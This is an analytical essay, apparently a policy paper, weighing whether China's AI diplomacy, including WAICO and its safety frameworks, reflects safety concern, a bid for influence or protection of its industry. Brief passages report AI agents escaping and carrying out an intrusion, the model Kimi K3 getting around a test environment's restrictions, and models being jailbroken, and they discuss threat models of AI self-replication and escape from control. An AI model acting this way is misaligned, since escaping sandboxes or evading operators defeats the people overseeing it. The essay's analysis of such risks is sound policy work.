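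A November 2025 report for the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led international organization, also combines concern about safety with complaints about export controls. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025). They argue that AI's risks cross borders, so no country can escape them or control them alone. They criticize unnamed countries for "technological blockades" but credit the United States with promoting the network of AI safety institutes. British and German academics contributed, although the writing group came entirely from Beijing institutions.

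Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua scholar, is more even-handed. In a 2026 English text that the Chinese portal NetEase reposted, Xiao says the barriers creating new digital divides include American chip controls and rules that require companies to keep data inside a country. China has such rules itself, so this is a quiet criticism of Chinese policy.

Ye Shulan and Li Mengting (2024) keep closer to the official complaint. In *全球人工智能治理*, an article in the journal of a Beijing institute for international studies, they call "exclusionary governance" a major obstacle and describe China as a forerunner that contributes its own proposals.

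### Whether to lead now

After the 2008 financial crisis, Chinese scholars argued about whether China should still follow Deng Xiaoping's advice to keep a low profile and never claim leadership. As *Shaping AI's Future?* recounts, those who agreed with Deng said that China was still far weaker than the United States and had enough problems at home. Their opponents replied that a passive China would have to accept rules written by the West. Xi's foreign policy has followed the opponents' view.

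AI looked like a good place to begin because its rules did not yet exist, whereas the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had been running for decades. By 2021, Chinese scholars generally agreed that China should be more active in governing AI. Their remaining disagreement is largely about what leading would achieve.

Xue thinks China has to lead because, for the first time, it is among the leading countries in an industrial revolution. He sees "little reason to expect more" from the United States at present. He also expects Chinese companies to benefit, both from working abroad and from new uses of AI that their customers there invent. Since he sees leading as both responsible and profitable, he does not have to say which consideration should come first.

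The strongest doubts come from Jiang Xiaojuan, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Jiang (2025), in *分布式 AI治理* (Distributed AI Governance), counts more than 200 sets of AI principles that governments, companies and other bodies issued between 2016 and mid-2022, and finds that they had very little effect. The European Union spent more than three years on its AI law, and ChatGPT appeared halfway through. Two years after the UN Secretary-General suggested an international AI agency, Jiang saw no progress towards one.

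She gives three reasons. Officials understand particular uses of AI less well than the people involved in them, companies have stronger incentives to develop AI than officials have to govern it, and laws take longer to write than new models take to build. She would therefore rely more on companies, users and technical communities.

In Jiang's best example, from early 2025, the Chinese company Tencent claimed permanent rights to whatever people uploaded to its Yuanbao assistant. Users protested, and Tencent rewrote the terms three times within a week, before the government had said anything. Jiang also approves of a safety-testing standard for AI agents that Chinese companies and Tsinghua University drew up with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. She still wants governments to deal with military AI and serious abuse, where users' complaints would achieve little.

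Jiang does not mention WAICO, which Li Qiang had proposed less than three months earlier, but her complaint about meetings that repeat agreed principles would apply to it if it did nothing practical. Yao partly answers this complaint. He calls scepticism about WAICO understandable and says its importance will depend on whether it provides what developing countries ask for, such as datasets, computing power and training. He also insisted that the July 2026 ceremony was the signing of an agreement and that the organization had not yet formally launched.

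Xue had described similar obstacles in March 2024, at a forum organized by a research centre of China's cabinet. *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (China Development Research Foundation, 2024) records four of them: law moves slowly, regulators and companies each lack information that the other has, making AI safe costs much more than misusing it, and several international bodies want to govern the same thing. Jiang concludes from such problems that central rule-making will disappoint, but Xue supports a new organization, which he thinks can put into practice what the UN agrees on.

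Ma Guang and Wang Liwen, legal scholars at Zhejiang University, accept in *国际软法视角下人工智能全球治理的现状与建议* (2024) that one set of binding rules is not feasible yet, but they want the UN to eventually turn the more mature voluntary principles into a framework convention. Depending on its terms, the convention could constrain China as well as the United States.

### Scholarship as evidence of policy

These authors have different kinds of ties to officials, and such ties can mean that scholars get their ideas from the government. In his Hangzhou speech, Ma Xinmin conveyed Xi's guidance and named questions that he thought academics should study. A later article on one of those questions may show only that its author followed his suggestion.

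Zhang Dongdong, a lecturer in Marxism at Dalian Maritime University, provides an extreme example of scholarship that follows the official line. Zhang (2024), in *三大全球倡议与人工智能全球治理的新理路*, finds that AI governance has deficits in development, security and civilization, the same three areas covered by the global initiatives Xi had already launched. The education ministry funded the work through a grant for research on American strategic narratives and how China should respond. The article is good evidence of the official line, but official documents already set out that line.

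Censorship keeps some views out of the published debate. *以联合国为"主渠道"的全球人工智能治理进程* (Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji, 2026) appeared online with a standard notice that a paper's contents must comply with state publishing regulations, a requirement listed before originality and research misconduct. None of the writers cited above argues that Xi's Initiative was a mistake or that WAICO's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. This is weak evidence that Chinese experts all agree, since anyone who held those views would have had trouble publishing them. The disagreements that do appear are more informative, because they suggest that officials have not settled the question, or at least don't mind people discussing it.

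Xue's interviewer asked what AI governance reveals about Chinese Communists, and mentioned that they had taken an interest in relativity during their years in Yan'an. Xue's praise of Xi's foresight in such an interview is almost no evidence of his own opinions. His ranking of loss of control as the most concerning risk is slightly better evidence because nobody had asked him to rank the risks, but it was also safe to say, since China's own proposals mention the danger.

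Some texts are clearly meant for foreigners. *China shaping AI governance mechanism* (Liang, 2025), published in the state's English-language newspaper China Daily, says AI creates risks "no country alone can manage". Cai may also adjust her writing to her audience. The English abstract of *Global AI Governance* (Cai, 2025), an article for China International Studies, presents China's approach as an alternative path to a more inclusive and equitable order. The Chinese report she wrote with Guan a year later is more cautious. But this is a single comparison, and an abstract has little room for doubts. Writing in Chinese doesn't guarantee candour either, since newsletters such as Pekingnology regularly translate Chinese texts and authors know it.

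Scholars also compete for officials' attention, and memorable phrases help them get it. Di's comparison with Mao is more likely to reach a minister than a careful paragraph about licensing terms. The essay doesn't show that ministers agree with him, and his contacts don't show that ministers asked him to write it.

If the government adopts a scholar's recommendation that it was not already following, that suggests the scholar had some influence. Chinese companies were releasing open models before Di recommended it, so their continuing to do so doesn't show that he had any influence. Large state subsidies for selling Chinese AI abroad at a loss would be better evidence that officials agree with him. If WAICO's projects included the clauses against lock-in that Cai and Guan recommend, that would suggest officials had put developing countries' interests ahead of Chinese suppliers' profits.

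## The case that China wants cooperation on AI safety

The best case for the safety explanation assumes only that China's leaders want the Communist Party to stay in power. An AI system that escaped human control, put tens of millions of people out of work or helped terrorists build a weapon would threaten the party's rule. Chinese leaders therefore have selfish reasons to prevent such disasters, including ones that begin in other countries, even if they care little about foreigners.

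### Why a controlling party would fear AI

Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) that one of the Chinese Communist Party's fears is that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". The party does not tolerate organizations in China that can act independently of it. An AI system that gathered its own resources and copied itself would be an independent rival that the police could not arrest.

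In September 2024, Chinese experts working under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published an official AI safety framework. They could not rule out that future AI would obtain outside resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In the second edition, a year later, they added a sudden leap in intelligence to the scenario and suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

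The second edition also covers terrorism and jobs. It warns that extremists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advises developers to keep sensitive material about them out of training data. It also predicts that demand for traditional labour will fall significantly. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* suggests that high-level officials fear unemployment, and that the party also worries about how anxious the public has become. Singer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* argues that China's rush to put AI into every part of society could accelerate unrest.

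Some of these fears give China more reason to cooperate than others. China can deal with unemployment largely by itself, but it cannot regulate an American laboratory. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Two months earlier, OpenAI agents had escaped and carried out an intrusion, which the model repository Hugging Face investigated with the help of a Chinese model.

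Even a selfish government might want safer AI laboratories abroad. As a hypothetical example, suppose that Chinese and American laboratories each have a 4% chance of causing a disaster that would reach China, for a combined risk of about 8%. If China cuts its own laboratories' risk to 1%, about 5% remains, four-fifths of it from America. If China can also help the American laboratories get down to 1%, the total falls to about 2%, so the second step protects China as much as the first.

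This argument supports sharing safety methods much better than it supports slowing down. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, which a country would probably want even its adversaries to have. The United States set a precedent by sharing technology with the Soviet Union to prevent accidental nuclear detonations. But a government that slows its own laboratories may lose the race to a rival, so even one that truly fears AI could refuse to slow down.

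### What China's leaders have said

Some of the earliest evidence that supporters cite is from the Politburo's 2018 study session on AI, where Xi told the party's top leaders to guard against AI's potential risks and keep it "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Senior leaders repeated that phrase for years, but Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, thinks that in context it referred to national security and sovereign control over the technology. The 2018 remarks are therefore weak evidence that China wants cooperation on AI safety.

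Later statements are more specific. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI, collected them in a memo, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In July 2023 China's ambassador told the UN Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press the stop button. In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Two months later Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that reckless competition would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

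China also signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit on AI safety in November 2023. China and the 28 other signatories, including the United States, acknowledged that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sheehan concedes that this proves little. The declaration placed no new requirements on anyone, and Chinese officials had often worried about being left out of international rule-making, so China had reason to sign regardless of what its leaders thought of the danger.

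Sheehan puts more weight on the Third Plenum decision of July 2024, the party leadership's plan for economic and social policy over the next five years. In it the leaders called for a system to supervise and regulate AI *anquan*, which can mean safety or security. Sheehan infers the meaning from context. The clause appears in a passage on public security, after food and drug safety and the control of biological hazards, and in the same part as disaster relief, while the leaders dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. He concludes that they had large-scale threats to the public in mind, comparable to industrial accidents or epidemics.

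This argues convincingly that the clause was not about censorship, but it does not show that the leaders meant loss of control. The clause directly follows one on cybersecurity, and the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A later article in the People's Daily did call for research on "frontier safety technology", but its author was an official in Jiangsu province.

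Xi himself was more explicit at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he said governments need laws, technological monitoring, and early warning and emergency response systems so that AI is "always under human control". He also called for constantly refining measures "to forestall loss of control". In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but doubts that it shows concern about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before had used "human control" more broadly, to include preserving human judgment and power.

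Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that Xi made safety the second of his four main points, whereas Chinese leaders used to leave it to the end of a speech or mention it briefly among other topics. The summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), includes the passage on human control but omits the sentence on loss of control. The numerical promises in the speech were all about giving developing countries access to AI.

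Speeches about AI safety take little effort, and Lu suggests a reason China might give them even if it doesn't fear AI. As Chinese models approach the frontier, China has more to gain from showing foreign customers and experts that it shares their concerns.

Supporters can reply that China's leaders say similar things at home. Xi had already called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response at a Politburo study session in April 2025, so his message to foreigners in Shanghai was not new. Sheehan and Singer make a similar argument about the second edition of the safety framework. Officials released it at China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later. Ten days after the release, the standards body began recruiting organizations to draft a formal standard for grading AI risks.

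China's AI Safety Governance Framework shows that some of the country's regulators take the dangers of AI seriously enough to plan for them, which makes it stronger evidence of concern than a speech. But the framework is not binding, and its drafters wrote that the first edition was meant to help carry out Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative. Both editions also came with an official English translation.

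### How the scientists' worries spread

Sheehan claims more broadly that the views of the Chinese elite have changed. In an interview with Colville (2024) in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, he described a "huge change" over about 18 months. Before then, people in China's AI industry sometimes raised AI safety in private, while the government treated AI regulation mainly as a way to manage public opinion.

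The change began among scientists. In 2021 Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo at its 2018 session, co-wrote a paper about self-improving AI. He and his co-authors concluded that without countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". In the same year an advisory committee of the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan, called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Two years later, Xi's Initiative contained almost the same words. This is the clearest case of the leadership adopting the experts' language, though it does not show how much of their reasoning the leadership also adopted.

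ChatGPT made AI safety a far more prominent subject. In May 2023 Chinese and Western academics and business leaders signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That October Xue and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in asking large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and signed a statement on red lines that AI developers should not cross. The head of Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI company, also signed it.

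Scientists who sign such statements are probably more worried than their colleagues. But Sheehan argues that their opinions count for more in China than in the United States, because Chinese academics fill the government's advisory bodies and company executives have less say. Xi has also sent Yao a personal letter, though it congratulated him on his career. Sheehan told Colville that "we don't really know" what the party's leaders understand about AI.

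Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that convenes discussions on AI safety, has contributed more evidence than argument to the case that China wants cooperation. It publishes interviews with Chinese experts, including the scientist Zeng Yi, who said that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that Concordia also worked with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory to produce a detailed process for managing the risks of frontier AI and to test Chinese and foreign models for those risks. The laboratory used testing software from the British government's AI safety institute. This shows that Chinese and British experts now look for some of the same dangers, and that Chinese researchers do practical safety work as well as sign letters.

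People who argue that China's views have changed also make large concessions. Sheehan wrote in 2024 that China's leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States as about AI's risks. A year later, he and Singer found that China still gave more weight to developing AI than to its risks, "in both rhetoric and practice". *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes the balance between control and growth as cyclical, shifting with China's view of its economy and its technological position. If that is right, a period of falling behind could undo much of the change.

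The change is hard to measure in the case of Gao Wen, the earliest prominent example in Sheehan's account. By 2024 he was calling human-level AI a distant possibility. On 2 December 2026 he told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that China should not impose restrictions that hinder AI because of "one concern or another", as Faisal (2026) reported in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. He still wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy, and his 2021 paper had recommended countermeasures, so he may not have changed his mind about the danger.

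Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organization concerned with technological competition, is more sceptical in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). She thinks the main Chinese debate is about whether to prioritise the party's control of information and society or the rapid spread of AI. She accepts that some Chinese experts worry about frontier AI, but says they have far less authority than the security and industrial agencies. This is largely compatible with Sheehan's evidence, which is much stronger on what scientists believe than on their influence over the government.

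### An institute with few powers

In February 2025 several of these experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at an event alongside an AI summit in Paris. They presented it as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The association is a network of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University. Yao, Xue and Zeng are among its leading figures, and its main public advocate is Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives the fullest account of the association, based on dozens of interviews.

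The association has an obvious weakness as evidence of intent. Singer, Elmgren and Guest found that it had no dedicated staff or budget, whereas the British institute began with £50 million a year and had more than 100 employees. The association's website was only in English. It was not set up to test models itself, and its main job was to represent China abroad. Singer and colleagues think the government probably backed it mainly to take part in global discussions.

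They respond that the association's members have abilities it lacks. The Shanghai laboratory and two other member institutions already evaluate models, although the quality of their work is sometimes unclear. The association gives its members' experts more standing with officials, and Xi's April 2025 remarks may show the experts' influence.

The association's focus on catastrophic risks is also slightly better evidence that China wants cooperation than the fact that the association exists. By early 2025 other countries were losing interest in these risks, and France and India had announced institutes without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control. China could have secured a place in international discussions the same way. Instead, the association's founding document discusses AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and calls for the means to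 stop dangerous models from spreading. Restricting the spread of models could affect Chinese companies more than most, since they lead in open-weight models.

But the experts may have chosen the subject themselves, and officials may only have allowed it. The wording also varies with the audience. The English text proposes "early warning thresholds" for dangerous systems, while the Chinese text proposes only early warning. "Safety" comes before "development" in the association's English name and after it in the Chinese one.

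### Human control or party control

When Chinese officials say that humans must control AI, they may mean that the party must. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, says that human control in China is effectively control by party bodies such as the internet regulator. Chen's September essay supports this reading. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that he listed six kinds of AI risk, including danger to the political regime. According to Lee, Chen began with political security and warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cautions Western researchers, including Sheehan, against assuming that Chinese ideas of safety are converging with their own.

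Chatham House is probably right that the party would do the controlling, but this weakens the safety view less than it seems to, because the party cannot control an AI system that no human can. A model that did not follow its developers' commands would not follow the regulator's either. The party therefore wants much the same thing on loss of control and terrorist weapons as a government that cares only about its citizens' lives.

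The two aims differ in other cases. A model that hid the truth about Chinese politics and never disobeyed an official would suit the party. If Chinese negotiators asked for joint rules on "harmful" information, or for a shared safety test that included political content, the party's interests would no longer match those of other governments. Foreign negotiators can often avoid this problem by agreeing on specific dangers, such as a model copying itself without permission, rather than on "human control" in general.

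### What the safety view predicts

Chinese leaders who fear loss of control over AI would be likely to pay people to look for that risk in Chinese models. A government that mainly wanted influence would be more likely to spend the money on conferences and foreign trainees. Singer, Elmgren and Guest would consider more domestic work by the association stronger evidence, and Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release. Chinese regulators already test models constantly for forbidden political material, so the value of more testing as evidence depends on what the tests cover. Government funding for tests of whether a model can evade its operators or help make a pathogen would be much better evidence.

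A government worried about accidents should also be willing to report its own. In August 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. If Chinese testers had found such a failure first and told other governments, they would have embarrassed a national champion and weakened China's claim to leadership. Reporting it despite that harm would suggest that China's concern was sincere. China and the United States agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). By mid-November, neither had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

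The hardest test of this case is whether China would accept limits on its own developers. When American AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as fearmongering. Chinese experts interviewed for *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) said that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. These reactions are weak evidence against the view that China wants to cooperate on safety, because a government that feared AI might also reject a pause that it expected to preserve its rival's lead. President Trump opposed the slowdown too.

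China may soon make a more revealing choice about open-weight models. Chatham House, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' models. If officials want to stop technology from leaking, they will restrict the best models only for foreigners, whatever the safety tests show. If they fear what the models could do, they will withhold those that fail the tests from Chinese users as well.

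## The case that China wants influence and legitimacy

WAICO's design suits a government seeking supporters better than one concerned mainly with the safety of frontier AI. It has its headquarters in Shanghai, offers training and technology, and imposes almost no obligations. No member other than China has companies near the frontier, so even if all the others signed very strict safety rules, American laboratories would be unaffected.

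Analysts who hold this view think China builds institutions to make state control of information seem normal, to recruit governments that will back China in other forums, and to offset US-led groups. This view is compatible with Chinese leaders fearing AI. A worried government could use WAICO to gain support while raising its safety concerns with Washington, where they would do more good. WAICO's membership is therefore fairly good evidence about its own purpose, but much weaker evidence about the rest of China's AI diplomacy.

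### Rules that only governments write

Michael Caster, who runs the China programme at the free-expression organization ARTICLE 19, argues that China uses the phrase "true multilateralism" to justify parallel institutions under its own leadership. His argument appears in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a set of expert comments that the Slovak think tank CEIAS published in August. The phrase rests on the norm of cyber sovereignty, the principle that each government decides what happens on its own networks. Caster thinks this norm leads to a system "functionally unencumbered by international human rights law". A government that censored its citizens could then reject foreign criticism as interference in its own affairs.

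Caster also thinks China is selective about the United Nations. It favors the parts of the UN's Global Digital Compact that leave decisions to governments, and is less supportive of the Internet Governance Forum, where companies, engineers and campaigners take part alongside officials. Caster may be right, but he has a stake in the argument because his organization, ARTICLE 19, is one of those campaigners and would lose influence if governments alone made the rules.

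In the week WAICO was founded, China also gave a UN cybersecurity forum a paper defending cyber sovereignty and each state's freedom to choose its AI technology. Caster reads the paper as defending state control of information and of the technology that supports it. But the demand for free choice is also an obvious response to American pressure on other countries to avoid Chinese suppliers.

*China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that China used to spread its influence mainly by exporting equipment, such as 5G networks and facial recognition systems, but now also tries to make the norms and institutions of AI governance mirror the party's authoritarian rules at home. Basu sees exports and diplomacy as complementary, since exports add to China's material power and diplomacy makes its approach look legitimate. For example, a Chinese language model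 might censor material about the right to protest wherever a customer installed it. That is plausible for a model used as supplied, although anyone with the skills can retrain an open-weight model.

Basu's main precedent is the spread of internet censorship. Few countries at first wanted anything like China's Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, but Iran, Russia, India and Indonesia now all restrict online content or shut down access at times. Basu concedes that such governments acted mostly for domestic reasons and were not simply copying China. If so, the spread of censorship is poor evidence of Chinese influence, though China could still offer these governments a respectable justification for restrictions they already wanted.

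### From a meeting in Shanghai to a vote in New York

Caster argues that WAICO can matter without replacing any existing body if governments get used to China's approach there and then promote it in more influential forums.

China first has to get governments to attend, and it has made this very easy. Of the eight that joined at the end of July 2026, only Brunei and Togo sent ministers, according to Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet. The other six signed through their diplomats in China. Members' officials can then expect invitations to regular meetings, and a host usually has more say than its guests over the agenda and the speakers.

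China then trains some of those officials. If the 5,000 training places that Xi pledged over five years all went to WAICO's 37 other members, each would get about 27 a year. That could easily cover everyone who drafts AI rules in a small government, though it is too few to change a country's workforce. People writing their country's first AI law are likely to start from the example they know best, and they may consult the people who taught them. China already has places to hold such courses, including a centre in Shanghai for the BRICS group of emerging economies and another with Laos.

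The next step is to write texts together. WAICO's founders have already signed one, which commits them to "extensive consultation and joint contribution for shared benefit", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Chinese diplomats have long used this formula for the Belt and Road. The formula is harmless, but Xinhua also says WAICO's priorities include building a policy consensus among members, so more texts are likely. Hypothetically, members might agree that every country may govern AI content according to its national conditions. Most governments would find that reasonable, but it would also permit censorship.

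Finally, China could cite such a text at the UN as the opinion of dozens of developing countries rather than its own. Basu expects China to build a preliminary consensus in WAICO and use it to coordinate positions at the UN. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, expects WAICO to give China "a standing constituency for its UN positions". If WAICO's 38 members voted together, they would have about a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly. China has done this less formally through a UN "group of friends" on AI capacity-building, which it chairs with Zambia and which includes eighty countries and UN entities.

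Most of this is still a prediction. According to Xinhua, China's foreign ministry was still promising on 9 November 2026 to get WAICO running. Trainees can like a course without following its advice, and members as different as Brazil and Iran may not agree on much. Basu also thinks wholesale agreement with China is unlikely, because a decade of Chinese and Russian cyber diplomacy has not produced it. The essay's other reason for doubt was that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions, but that stopped being true within two months. Still, a government can join WAICO for the technology without adopting China's norms, so the signatures do not show that China has persuaded members to accept its views on how to govern AI.

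Blablová doubts that the analysis should start with norm-setting. She sees WAICO so far as mostly a collection of projects China was already running with individual countries. She thinks norms may spread more through Chinese infrastructure and models than through documents, in which case foreign governments should pay less attention to WAICO's declarations and more to what its members install. She also mentions studies that found some leading Chinese models easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. If WAICO led to stricter testing of those models, China's pursuit of influence would make other countries safer.

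### Recognition abroad and authority at home

The Communist Party does not win its authority in competitive elections, so it has to justify its rule in other ways, such as by claiming to have restored China to a leading place in the world. Foreign leaders who come to Shanghai to join a Chinese organization help make that claim believable. They may also help the party defend censorship, because a Chinese citizen who objects to it has a harder case to make if dozens of governments have endorsed the principle behind it.

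The party presents such events with care. In its report on the signing, the People's Daily named the deputy prime ministers of Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan and added that the UN Secretary-General was there. The next day Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, stood at Xi's right for the group photograph, spoke second and opened his speech in Mandarin. Assel Bitabar describes the scene in *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, and says officials settle such arrangements in advance.

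None of this shows whether Chinese readers were impressed. The People's Daily put the signing on page two, and most governments publicize their foreign guests. Jobs and prices probably affect people's opinion of the party much more than an AI organization does. Legitimacy at home is a plausible side benefit for China's leaders, but there is little evidence that it was a main reason for founding WAICO.

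### Scoring fifteen institutions

The most systematic comparison of WAICO with its rivals comes from Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a draft from June. They coded fifteen AI governance bodies and documents on who may join and what each one emphasizes. For the second question they gave each principle 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on its prominence, and combined five of the scores into an index:

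orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

They rated breadth of membership separately, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for a body open to every state.

| Body or document | Orientation | Breadth |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | +2.0 | 1.00 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 |
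| UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | −1.5 | 0.30 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 |

The paper gives only the totals, so this breakdown is illustrative. If WAICO's founding statement earned full marks for sovereignty, development and openness, and half marks for rights and safety, its score would be (1 + 1 + 1) − (0.5 + 0.5) = +2.0. The G7 process would get its −1.5 with half a mark for openness, none for sovereignty or development, and full marks for rights and safety.

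WAICO's total of +2.0 doesn't mean that China left safety out, because it could also come from (1 + 1 + 1) − (0 + 1), with no marks for rights and full marks for safety. The index is also lopsided, since it adds scores for three principles and subtracts scores for two. A document that fully stressed all five would score +1.0, the same as UNESCO's.

Guey and colleagues find that only WAICO and China's own 2023 Initiative combine membership open to all with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. They conclude that China designed WAICO to fill this gap, and that it is most likely to become "a caucus with an address", where developing countries agree on a position and take it to larger forums. Basu expects something similar. But the gap depends on the cutoff for a "strong" emphasis. UNESCO's recommendation is also universal and scores half a point less than the Initiative, the smallest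 difference that one coding decision can make.

The scores also warrant caution because four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University and the team did not test whether independent coders would reach the same scores. The team finished before WAICO existed, so it coded the organization's stated design. Above all, the scores cannot show motive, since China would publish much the same founding statement whether it wanted to help poor countries or to win their votes.

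The authors predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries, set no political conditions for entry, and share few members with the Global Partnership on AI, which mostly advanced economies founded in 2020 around democratic values. All three predictions look right so far. Most of the founders are African or Asian, and of the founders from elsewhere that MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* names, only Brazil and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership. This supports the study's account of WAICO's position among other bodies but provides no new evidence about motive.

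### Washington's draft letter

American officials evidently believe that China is competing with them for supporters. On 15 August 2026, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling partner countries to choose between the two camps. According to the report, carried by AsiaOne as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), the draft was for the 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI in June. Some of them also belong to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and AI models.

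In the draft, officials wrote that Pax Silica membership was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They did not name China, but an official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways". The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the United States would send it or whether the wording might change. The State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents".

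The letter is evidence of what Washington fears, and only very indirect evidence of what Beijing wants. WAICO sets no such condition, but that does not rule out China building a bloc. Even a government seeking influence would avoid an ultimatum it expected to fail, and many countries could not accept the consequences of choosing China.

If China had demanded exclusive loyalty, Kazakhstan would probably have stayed out of WAICO. It signed the Pax Silica declaration in June and the WAICO agreement three weeks later, and as of late October it was the only country in both, according to RUSI. Both of its national supercomputers use American Nvidia chips, and it had to wait for an American export licence before starting the first. If the United States demands exclusive loyalty, some countries may leave WAICO, but China's complaint about exclusive groups will become more convincing.

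### Grounds for building a rival body

Defenders of China can accept nearly all of this and argue that there is nothing wrong with it, because every great power seeks influence through institutions. Basu acknowledges that the United States shaped internet governance to reflect democratic values and to benefit Western companies. American officials are also open about their aims for AI. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack."

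Countries outside the Western groups also have a fair complaint. Guey and colleagues coded eight Western and like-minded bodies for their emphasis on closing the gap in AI between rich and poor countries. Six scored zero, and none scored high. Several of these bodies admit only states that share their values. Tokayev said in Shanghai that no country should remain only a consumer of AI, and a government that agrees has good reason to join a body that promises to help. China also has a grievance, because it cannot join the G7 regardless of its conduct on AI.

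This is a strong reply to anyone who treats the pursuit of influence as sinister in itself. It does not show that China has some other motive, and Togo's reasons for joining WAICO do not explain why China founded it. Caster would say that the important difference is what each power promotes, and that a body without human rights standards is worse than one with them, whatever its founder's grievances. But the United States has recently withdrawn from the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights on the internet, and from the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build their cyber skills. Without Chinese help, some governments may get very little.

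The evidence that China wants supporters is much stronger than the evidence that it wants them to accept censorship. WAICO's terms, its membership and the offers of training all fit a search for supporters. The claim about censorship rests mostly on China's record with the internet, because the priorities announced for WAICO do not include control of information. Caster himself describes China's bid for leadership as "more aspirational than impactful" for now, and advises Europe to watch which countries join WAICO after Serbia.

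## The case that China is protecting its own AI development

Influence abroad may matter to China's leaders mainly because it helps the country's AI industry. Xi has said that "failure to develop is the greatest source of insecurity". A government that believes this will judge an AI agreement largely by its effect on Chinese companies. Those companies need advanced chips and foreign customers, and international rules that slowed them down would hurt them.

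This explanation usually predicts the same behaviour as the explanation that China is seeking influence. Their predictions differ when China would have to give away technology to win supporters. If China mainly wanted supporters, it would give them its best models, but if it were protecting its industry, it would withhold anything that might help a competitor.

### Ambition and fear of isolation

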